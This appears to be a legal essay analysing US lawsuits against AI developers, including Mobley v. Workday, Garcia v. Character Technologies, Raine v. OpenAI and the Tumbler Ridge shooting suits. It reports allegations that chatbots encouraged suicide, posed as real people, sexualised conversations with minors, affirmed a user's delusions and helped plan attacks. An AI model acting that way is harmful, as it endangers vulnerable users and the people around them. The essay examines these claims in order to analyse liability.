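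More facts would not have helped some of the claims that novelists brought against OpenAI in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. Besides copyright infringement, they alleged that the company had handled their books negligently. A negligence claim fails without a duty of care, however careless the defendant was. Martínez-Olguín, who also had this case, dismissed the claim in February 2024 because the novelists had not alleged that OpenAI owed them any legal duty to safeguard their works (Howard and Russell 2024, *Tremblay v. OpenAI, Inc*).

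That July the judge also dismissed their unfair competition claims, this time without leave to amend. Federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that cover essentially the same wrong, according to Akin Gump's *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case* (2024). The central claim, that OpenAI had infringed copyright by training on the books, went ahead.

In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination. Workday sells software that other businesses use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has a finance degree and has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. He named none of those employers in the suit, and his difficulty was that Workday itself had never considered employing him.

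Mobley sued under federal discrimination laws that apply to employers and employment agencies, and he called Workday an employment agency. Judge Lin, who later heard xAI's case, dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday was one, according to the law firm Proskauer. Mobley filed again the next month and added two theories, one of which was that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

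Lin accepted that theory in July 2024. The statutes define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a business that hands its screening of applicants to Workday plausibly makes Workday its agent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) again rejected the employment agency theory, because such agencies find candidates and Workday only sorts people who have already applied. It also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice falls harder on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

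Workday had argued that Congress should decide whether to cover software vendors. At the hearing, Lin asked its lawyer to suppose that a vendor secretly built a tool that rejected everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers who bought it had no idea. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the discrimination to be sued for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be sued either, nobody would be liable. Lin saw no need for a new statute, because Congress had already closed that gap by using the word "agent" in existing law.

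Mobley also avoided the information circle by relying on facts he could learn without seeing Workday's algorithms. He had applied for one customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Workday's website advertised that its software could automatically move candidates forward or dispose of them. From these facts, Lin found it plausible that a machine had made the decision.

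The best objection to the ruling is that an agent in law acts under someone else's control, and it is odd to say that employers control Workday when they can't inspect its scoring rules. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) answers that the right to control is enough, even if nobody exercises it, and that employers keep this right because they can switch features off, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Chang would not count a vendor that merely stores applications in a database as an agent.

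This answer is persuasive as far as it goes, and it has the practical advantage of putting liability on the company best able to test and repair the tool. An appeals court may still disagree. In 1993 the federal appeals court for California held that individual supervisors are not liable as agents under two of these statutes, and Workday argues that the same reasoning protects vendors. Lin thought it did not, because Workday is a large company and its customers do not control it as tightly as an employer controls a supervisor.

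### Where Mobley's case stands

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants nationwide aged forty and over so that they could join his age claim. Lawyers call this preliminary certification of a collective action, a group suit that people must opt into. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the test at that point is only "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", and the sole consequence is that people receive a notice. Press reports made the decision sound like a verdict, but after discovery the defendant can ask the judge to look more closely and break up the group.

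Workday had speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". According to Chang, Workday has disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. More than 15,000 people have joined the group.

Mobley's lawyers then almost wasted the discovery they had won. In January 2026, two days before a major filing was due, Lin wrote that they seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Workday had given the lawyers a list of its customers in October, but they had not demanded documents from any of them. They had also apparently gone months without downloading whole batches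 of Workday's own documents. Lin postponed the deadline but told them to explain how they would do better.

In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that it doesn't, as HR Dive (2026) reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal on that question before the case ended, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

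On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined. It also argues that applicants report the same silence or rejection from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

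Discovery may not supply the facts a plaintiff is missing. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age at all, because the data the company handed over contains no ages. A company can produce only the records it has, and a developer that never measured a harm may have no useful ones. The plaintiffs might still estimate ages from graduation dates or ask the employers, which makes the months their lawyers lost a more serious setback.

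Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

### Why a first dismissal is often not the end

Mobley's case was dismissed at first, and the plaintiffs have since recovered from other dismissals. In March 2026 Lin dismissed the claim of one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint didn't explain how hiring software would detect either condition. The lawyers refiled three weeks later, alleging that the tools could detect signs such as employment gaps and past medical leave, which often go with illness.

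The plaintiffs' lawyers repaired the California claims in the same way. Lin had found too little connection between the state and applicants who lived elsewhere, so the lawyers added an allegation that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. In June she let both sets of claims proceed, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday had argued only that the plaintiffs had no permission to add the new disability allegations, not that the allegations were insufficient.

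For these repairs, the lawyers needed a different legal category, a fact about the company's headquarters and a more careful account of how the tool might work, none of which required internal Workday documents. xAI also had a second chance, and more money to spend on it, but it needed proof of what OpenAI's staff knew and did. Readers therefore can't learn much from the dismissal of an AI lawsuit until they know what was missing and who has it.

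Amending a complaint takes time even when it works. Mobley needed nearly seventeen months to get from his first complaint to a ruling that any of it could proceed. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, employment lawyer Heather Bussing calls the cycle of complaints and challenges a "merry go round". Bussing guesses that Workday means to fight everything and delay, partly to narrow the case enough to settle it before an unfavourable precedent emerges. Motions to dismiss are supposed to save everyone money, but a defendant can wear down a plaintiff who has less money by filing one against each new complaint.

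Copyright owners have had an easier time, partly because Congress set damages for infringement that don't require proof of loss. An owner who registered a work in time can claim between $750 and $150,000 for it, depending on how deliberate the copying was. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors, the judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. The case covered about 500,000 works, so even the minimum award would have come to $375 million.

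Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a work, and the court gave its final approval in July 2026, according to Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026), in *AI Litigation Roundup*. The writers who sued did not have to show that Anthropic had been careless or that any particular copy had cost them a sale, whereas a person hurt by a badly tested chatbot usually has to prove both carelessness and damage.

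## Death and injury claims: product, speech, duty and cause

A family suing over a death can easily show a concrete injury, and it often has a transcript of what the chatbot told the person who died. The developer's lawyers therefore argue that a chatbot is not a product, that its words are free speech, that the company owed no duty to the person who got hurt, or that the user caused the harm.

The fullest ruling on these arguments is still a Florida federal judge's May 2025 decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. It does not bind other judges, but lawyers on both sides of the later suits start their arguments from it.

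### What the judge decided in Garcia

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the characters had drawn him into sexual conversations, posed as real people and encouraged him when he talked about dying. She sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The founders had worked at Google before starting Character Technologies and later returned there.

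Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, in an order that Garcia later submitted to a Senate subcommittee (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). Conway kept the claims for strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and wrongful death. She also kept a claim for deceptive trade practices, because Garcia alleged that the characters insisted they were real people and that her son believed them. A claim for unjust enrichment survived, over the subscription fees and personal data that the company took from a child. So did a claim for negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety statute as carelessness, based on a Florida law against simulating sexual acts live online for a child under 16.

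The defendants objected that Garcia had lumped them together. Conway agreed that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but, unlike the judge in *Cousart v. OpenAI*, she thought each defendant could tell what it was accused of.

Conway dismissed one claim for good, the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually expect offensive physical contact for that claim. The characters had also addressed the son, not the mother, who did not know about the conversations. Conway also dismissed Alphabet, but without prejudice. She put off deciding whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders, who could raise the issue again after Garcia had gathered evidence on it.

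Conway kept Google in the case although it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the app's underlying technology and helped integrate it, which can make a company liable in Florida as the maker of a defective component. She also alleged that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies sell a dangerous product. This aiding-and-abetting claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. To show that knowledge, Garcia could point to work by Google's own employees on the dangers of LaMDA, the earlier Google model that she said was the basis for Character.AI.

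The order does not support the law professor Eric Goldman's worry, in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that it could make every company that lets others build on its model strictly liable for what they build. Conway wrote that merely using technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough, and she relied on allegations that Google had contributed intellectual property and tailored its computing services to this one customer. But she also counted renting out specialised chips, an ordinary business, as part of Google's involvement, so cloud providers have some reason to be nervous.

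The aiding and abetting claim also gives developers some reason not to study risks. Google's researchers had written down the risks, and Garcia used their work against the company. A developer that never studied the risks would be harder to hold liable for aiding and abetting, although it could still be found negligent for failing to look.

Goldman notes that Google may have dealt with its employees' concerns after 2021, a possibility Conway could not consider at the pleading stage. The case settled, so nobody tested the point later.

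### Whether a chatbot is a product

If a chatbot is a product, a family can sue under strict product liability without proving that the company was careless. Florida's supreme court adopted a standard summary of that rule, which gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. American courts have generally refused to extend the rule to ideas and words. One judge rejected a product claim by a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son.

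In a 1991 case, the federal appeals court that covers California distinguished products from information. Two mushroom gatherers had become critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and they sued its publisher. The court held that the information in a book is not a product. It accepted that an aeronautical chart is a product, because pilots use it as a tool, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one too. People use chatbots both as sources of information and as tools, sometimes in the same conversation.

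Character Technologies argued that its app was a service rather than a product. Conway separated Garcia's complaints about what the characters had said concerning sex and suicide from her complaints about how the company had built the app. Garcia alleged that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and programmed the characters with human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on a Florida trial court's ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, in a suit by a man who said the app had distracted the driver who hit him.

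*AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026), by McWaters and Stubblefield, two lawyers at the firm Hollingsworth, traces Conway's division to suits over social media, where courts had already argued about "product", "defect" and "design choices". Judges in those suits had disagreed. A California state judge thought Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state compared the alleged faults in several platforms to faults in physical goods.

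Goldman calls the division "completely nonsensical". He argues that nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does, and that an app's design is part of its maker's expression. He also argues that a missing age check can't be a defect, because the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech forbids the government to require one. The Supreme Court weakened that last argument a month after Conway's ruling, when it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages.

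Goldman's wider objection has more force against chatbots than against social media. On a social network, a judge can separate a post that another user wrote from the feature that showed it to a child. That is harder with a chatbot, because its maker trained the system that composes every sentence. A character's claim to be a real woman is both something it said and something its maker could have prevented. Conway treated human mannerisms as part of the design, and much depends on whether other judges do the same, because the families' main complaint is that these products imitate an affectionate person.

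Judge Conway classed only Character.AI's app as a product, and only for some of Garcia's claims. She had not decided whether the output was protected speech. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, overstated the ruling by announcing that the company's language model was a product and that its output was not protected speech.

OpenAI makes the service argument in San Francisco, where one court now manages most of the ChatGPT injury suits that families have filed in California's state courts. Judge Stephen Murphy brought 12 of them together in February 2026 under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, and paused further challenges to the complaints until a permanent judge took over (Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026)). The plaintiffs who had asked for the cases to be brought together say that ChatGPT's makers gave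 it a persistent memory, human-like empathy and a habit of agreeing with users, and that these features fostered psychological dependency. OpenAI supported the request, but two plaintiffs opposed it, including Matthew Raine, who was among the first to sue after his 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025.

The number of suits has grown quickly. In July 2026 the court had about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Four more arrived on one day that October, the same day eight state attorneys general sued over the same product (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Focal News counted 33 by December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

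No ruling had emerged by December 1 on OpenAI's argument that it provides a service rather than a product. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published that day, describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. If Schulman accepts the argument, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still claim negligence.

### Whether the output is protected speech

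An award of damages counts as government action, so the First Amendment can block a private lawsuit as well as a law. Media companies have often used this defense. In 1979 a federal judge in Florida rejected a suit by a teenager who blamed television violence for a killing he had committed.

Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote, and that a ruling for Garcia would take this right away. It did not claim that the characters themselves had rights. Garcia replied that the company could not assert its users' rights and that a chatbot's output is not speech, because no one intends to express anything by it.

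Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it with a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young male customers. On the larger issue, she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

Her reason was that the defendants had relied mostly on analogies to video games and social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected, without explaining what makes the characters similar. Video games convey ideas through plot and dialogue, and a social media company expresses itself by choosing what to show. Conway then turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett had asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it has a language model moderate its site and decide what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI was more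 like Barrett's example.

The speech analysis is the weakest part of Conway's order. Goldman points out that Barrett was musing in an opinion that is not law, and that stringing words together is what speech means. The free-speech group FIRE, writing about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis cursory. She could have found that the output was speech and still let the case continue, because the First Amendment does not protect all speech. Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with suicide, and rejected her free-speech defence. Other courts have protected speech more. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on encouraging suicide but left the ban on assisting it in place. A judge can decide from the transcript whether a chatbot's messages resemble encouragement or assistance,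 without a theory of what language models are.

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged Conway to send the question to an appeals court immediately, warning that uncertainty would discourage people from speaking. The case settled before any appeals court ruled on the question. OpenAI has since taken up the argument, saying in November 2026 that "conversations with AI" deserve the same protection as books and video games, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

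Comparing chatbots to books and video games is doubtful because a chatbot replies to one person, who may have told it minutes earlier that they want to die. A novelist cannot know that a particular reader is in danger. This difference does not stop a chatbot's words from being speech, but it makes the user's private situation part of the exchange, as in the Massachusetts case.

Technology companies sued over harmful content have usually relied on a different law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which is why people can rarely sue a social network over another user's post. The protection does not apply if the company helped to create the content, even in part.

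A chatbot's developer has obvious trouble meeting that condition. During a 2023 argument in a case about Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that an AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking and choosing other people's content, and so would not be protected. The best counterargument is that a model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to what a user typed. That argument might work for a search summary that repeats a false claim from a website. It might have helped Character Technologies a little, since users create many of the characters on its app. But it fits poorly with an original reply to a distressed teenager, and the company based its motion on the First Amendment instead.

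The Section 230 and First Amendment defences are also in tension. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled in 2024 that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations to a ten-year-old girl, because they were TikTok's own expression. A developer that says its chatbot's words are its own speech therefore gives up the claim that they are somebody else's. Goldman thinks the argument about users' rights appealed to the defendants because it let them avoid saying who the speaker was. He also thinks it deprived them of their strongest First Amendment arguments. He is uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right to receive messages that the listener allegedly could not stop reading and used to harm himself.

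### Duty to the people a user harms

The law rarely imposes a duty of care to prevent another person's suicide or crime. The usual exceptions involve custody or a special relationship, such as that between a hospital and a patient it has confined.

Garcia conceded that nobody at Character Technologies had physical custody of her son. She argued that the company's control over the app was enough, but Conway found no authority for that. Conway relied instead on a broader rule from a Florida case about a power company, under which a duty arises when someone creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and can control it. Because Garcia had repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the risks, releasing the app to the public was enough to create a duty.

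That rule fits a case about the user's own death. Cases in which a user attacks other people are harder, because the victims had no dealings with the developer. Two groups of lawsuits against OpenAI raise this issue.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued OpenAI. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She replied that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI either (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting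 Suit*).

The other attack was in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI said it had banned her account in June 2025 for violent content and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided the danger was not imminent enough. It is therefore harder for OpenAI to argue here than in Florida that it could not have known of the danger.

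The victims' families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. In a December 7, 2026 motion, OpenAI mainly argues that it does not have the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, then killed her. California's supreme court held that the therapist had to take reasonable care to protect her, even though she was not the therapist's patient.

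OpenAI has a good argument that its scale sets it apart from a therapist. A therapist knows the patient, hears the threat in person and can name the victim. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, by OpenAI's count. If the company wrongly reported one user in 100,000 each week, police would receive 7,000 false reports a week, and each would send officers to someone who had been venting or writing a crime novel. If the duty begins when the company notices a threat, the company might also stop looking for threats to avoid it.

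But the families probably need *Tarasoff* for only one of their two allegations. The first is that OpenAI knew something and failed to tell the police, and this claim probably requires a special relationship like the therapist's. The second is that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely. A company that adds to a danger owes ordinary care even without a special relationship, just as a bar that serves a drunk driver is in a different position from a passer-by who watches him leave. OpenAI's motion is strongest if the judge sees the case as a failure to warn.

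OpenAI disputes the facts in the second complaint. It says the plaintiffs quoted the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT turned the shooter down over 1,800 times and, on more than 500 occasions, suggested that she get professional help. OpenAI also denies that updates in the autumn of 2025 made violent content easier for her to get (Bot Mutiny). Those figures may matter a great deal to a jury, but they should matter less at the pleading stage unless the transcripts the plaintiffs rely on plainly contradict the complaint. They also help the plaintiffs a little, because a company can hardly say that nothing stood out about an account with 1,800 refusals.

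The aiding and abetting claim will be difficult. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against Twitter and other platforms by the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack. The Court reasoned that the platforms had offered the group the same service as everyone else. Conway could distinguish that case in *Garcia* because Google had tailored its services to one customer. ChatGPT is open to the public, although, unlike Twitter, it writes an individual reply to each user.

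### Whether the Tumbler Ridge suits belong in Canada

OpenAI also wants the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting out of American courts. After talks with a mediator broke down, lawyers announced 30 new suits for witnesses in early September 2026, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from the talks (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026) and argued that any legal action over the deaths should take place in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

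Lawyers call this argument *forum non conveniens*. A court with the power to hear a case may still dismiss it if a court in another country is much better placed to hear it. The attack happened in British Columbia, where the victims, the police and most of the witnesses were, and American judges give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to an American plaintiff's. One factor against dismissal is that the engineers and managers who decided what to do about the account worked for a company in San Francisco.

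OpenAI can still argue that the case belongs in British Columbia, but the province weakened that argument by itself suing the company in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the suit days after the motions and complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's central claim is that OpenAI failed to notify the authorities (Moon (2026), *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

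Having the claims heard in Canada would cost OpenAI far less than losing in California. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, and British Columbia's wrongful death law gives parents nothing for grief. Parents there can therefore recover very little for the death of a child who earned no wages. A developer that expected foreign victims to sue in their own countries would have less reason to spend money on protecting them.

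The motions to dismiss were still undecided on December 7. The only ruling that week was on a side issue and went against OpenAI. A federal judge refused to keep all of the shooter's conversations secret and allowed only narrow redactions (Bot Mutiny).

### Whether the user's act breaks the chain of cause

A company that breaches a duty of care is liable only if the breach was a proximate cause of the harm. Courts traditionally treated a suicide or a deliberate crime as a new cause that ended everyone else's responsibility. They now mostly ask whether the act was foreseeable. If the defendant's conduct was careless because it created a risk of that act, the act does not excuse the defendant. For example, a landlord who leaves the locks broken in a building with frequent break-ins can still be liable for harm done by a burglar.

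In *Garcia*, Conway dealt with cause mainly under the failure-to-warn claim and did not separately decide whether the suicide broke the chain of causation. The defendants argued that a warning would have made no difference, because Garcia had never shown that she read software warnings or monitored her son's devices. Conway knew of no rule that made a plaintiff plead a history of heeding warnings. She found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers.

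The best-developed argument about cause is in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, had discouraged him from turning to his family and had helped him plan his death. In its answer that November, OpenAI said Adam had misused the product, because its terms of use forbid anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid all users to bypass its safety measures. It also said that he had shown risk factors for self-harm, including suicidal thoughts, for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis help more than 100 times.

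The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work, and that OpenAI had no explanation for the chatbot's behaviour in the last hours of his life.

The misuse defence looks weak under California law. Misuse excuses a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Teenagers often ignore terms of service, and a company that installs safeguards against conversations about suicide has foreseen such conversations.

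Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts raise the better question of whether he would have died anyway. A jury would have to decide that, and the transcripts alone could not settle it. In California, the family must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, though not that it was the only cause. A defendant is not excused because the victim was already vulnerable. But a real chance that Adam would have died without the chatbot could defeat the claim or reduce what a settlement is worth.

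The crisis prompts could help either side. They are evidence that OpenAI took care, but also that the system detected more than 100 times that the user was in danger and then continued the conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, when a lonely user is likely to need them most.

AI developers can also argue, as makers of ordinary products cannot, that nobody can predict what a language model will write. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that if no one could foresee the specific words, a court may struggle to call the harm foreseeable. Some scholars answer that courts should ask whether the type of failure was foreseeable, not the exact sentence. A developer may not know which user will receive a harmful reply, but it knows that some will. Yao accepts this as a basis for a duty of care but thinks it does not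 tell a court how to divide the blame between developer and user. He proposes reading the whole conversation log to find the point at which the system departed from what the user had asked for. In the companion-chatbot cases, where the system drifts towards encouraging self-harm without being told to, Yao would hold the developer responsible.

The general approach seems right for these suits. Developers test for bad replies about suicide and violence because they expect them, so a reply of that kind is not a surprise. California's AB 316 also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing simply that it acted autonomously. Defendants can still dispute cause and foreseeability on other grounds.

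Two suits over deaths in Connecticut show how much depends on which victim's estate is suing. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His estate says ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. The bank that handles Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco in December 2025, and that suit is now one of the coordinated cases. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court later that month.

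OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit because it overlapped with the first. He refused in April 2026, deciding only that the two cases could run side by side. He did not decide whether either estate had a good claim, although Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* makes it sound as if he did.

His reasons do bear on cause. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that led Soelberg to kill his mother is not necessarily the same question as whether it led him to kill himself. OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other, which matters for the claim that it failed to warn. Adams's estate also has to show that OpenAI owed her a duty even though she was not the one talking to ChatGPT. Soelberg's estate does not have that problem, but a jury may have less sympathy for a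 man who killed his mother.

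## What happens to the suits that survive: arbitration, discovery, settlement and bankruptcy

Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025. She then settled, so no jury will hear it, and the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Claims against this small company have gone through arbitration, discovery, settlement and bankruptcy, so they are the best guide so far to what a family gets when its suit survives a motion to dismiss.

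### A Texas family and the terms of service

In December 2024, two months after Garcia, a mother in Texas sued Character Technologies in federal court. Her autistic son, then 17, had started to harm himself after months on the app. According to the complaint, he told a character that his parents limited his screen time, and it replied that it could understand why some children kill their parents.

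The company argued that the boy had accepted its terms of service, which require arbitration. An arbitrator, often a retired judge, hears and decides the dispute in private, without a jury. Each side gets less discovery than in court, and the loser has almost no right of appeal. The court sent the family's claims to arbitration without deciding whether they had merit.

In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the mother said her son lives in a treatment center and needs constant monitoring to stay alive. She also said that Character Technologies had insisted on arbitration and then failed to take part in it, and that the company's terms limited its liability to $100. The company denied ever arguing that her case was worth only $100.

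In most states, a minor who accepts the terms with a click can cancel the contract, and a parent who never agreed to them can argue that they don't cover her own losses. But many arbitration clauses let the arbitrator decide whether the clause is valid, and since 2010 the Supreme Court has told judges to respect that. So a family with a good argument against arbitration may still have to present it to an arbitrator.

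Fear of bad publicity probably limits how often companies use these clauses after a death. In 2024 Disney tried to send a widower's suit to arbitration, arguing that he had agreed to it when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service. His wife had died of an allergic reaction after eating at a restaurant in a Disney World shopping complex. Disney dropped the demand soon after news outlets reported it.

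Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, which makes it reasonable for an argument over a subscription fee, but it is a poor way to deter dangerous design. The company may still have to pay, but other parents don't hear about the case, and the decision does not bind anyone in the next dispute. The Texas suit never reached an arbitration decision. The company agreed to settle it, along with other suits, in January 2026, and the family released its claims, giving up the right to sue over them.

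### What surviving the motion gave Garcia

FIRE notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Character Technologies asked for an early appeal and didn't get one, so after May 2025 it had to go through discovery or settle.

The suits that families, school districts and states have brought against social media companies since 2022 show what discovery can turn up. Their lawyers obtained records of Project Mercury, a study that Meta began in 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and has said that its method was flawed. The public learned of the study in November 2025 from a court filing that quoted the records.

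The study became public only through a court filing because judges usually let companies mark the documents they hand over as confidential. The plaintiff's lawyers can use them in the case, but journalists, regulators and other families see them only if they come up in open court or a judge unseals them. If a case settles during discovery, the public may therefore learn nothing beyond what was in the complaint.

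Plaintiffs have to hand over evidence too. This can be brutal for a grieving family, which may have good reasons to avoid discovery even after winning the right to it. OpenAI asked Adam Raine's parents for a list of the people who attended his memorial, along with videos and eulogies. The Texas mother told the senators that Character Technologies had made her son testify from a psychiatric institution, against the advice of the people treating him.

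On January 7, 2026, court filings showed that Character Technologies, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. Garcia's agreement came less than eight months after the judge refused to dismiss her case. The terms are confidential, but Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists a public dispute in February over legal fees. An Orlando law firm said it was owed a share of the settlement and had not been kept informed about the deal, and a former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless". The court did not formally close Garcia's case until October 2026, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026).

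A bereaved mother's decision to settle is understandable, but it makes later lawsuits harder for other families. No appeals court will now rule on Judge Conway's decision that the app was partly a product, or on her doubts that its output was speech, so every later plaintiff has to argue both points again. Other developers know that Character Technologies and Google paid something, but without knowing the sum, they can't work out how much it would have been worth spending on more testing.

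Companies gain more from this secrecy than plaintiffs do. Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that parties who are often in court settle the cases they expect to produce bad precedents and fight the ones they expect to win, so published law shifts in their favor. Someone who sues only once has little reason to care how the case affects later ones. Class action settlements are less secret because a judge must approve them in public. AI companies therefore all know how much Anthropic agreed to pay book authors, but the amounts paid to settle suits over children's deaths are not common knowledge.

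### What bankruptcy does to a claim

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. It estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million.

A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts nearly every private lawsuit against the company, whatever its stage. The stay is meant to keep the quickest creditors from taking everything, so it helps injured people who would otherwise be too slow to collect. They must file a claim in the bankruptcy and wait. They keep the right to have an ordinary federal trial court decide an injury or wrongful death claim, but the bankruptcy judge can estimate the claim's value if a trial would delay the bankruptcy.

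Injured people also rank low among the creditors. Lenders with a right to particular assets get the value of those assets first. The costs of the bankruptcy, including the company's lawyers and bankers, are paid next, followed by certain unpaid wages and taxes. The people the company hurt share what remains with suppliers, landlords and other ordinary creditors, in proportion to what each is owed, and only shareholders rank below them. A family that has signed a settlement but not yet received the money is normally an ordinary creditor too.

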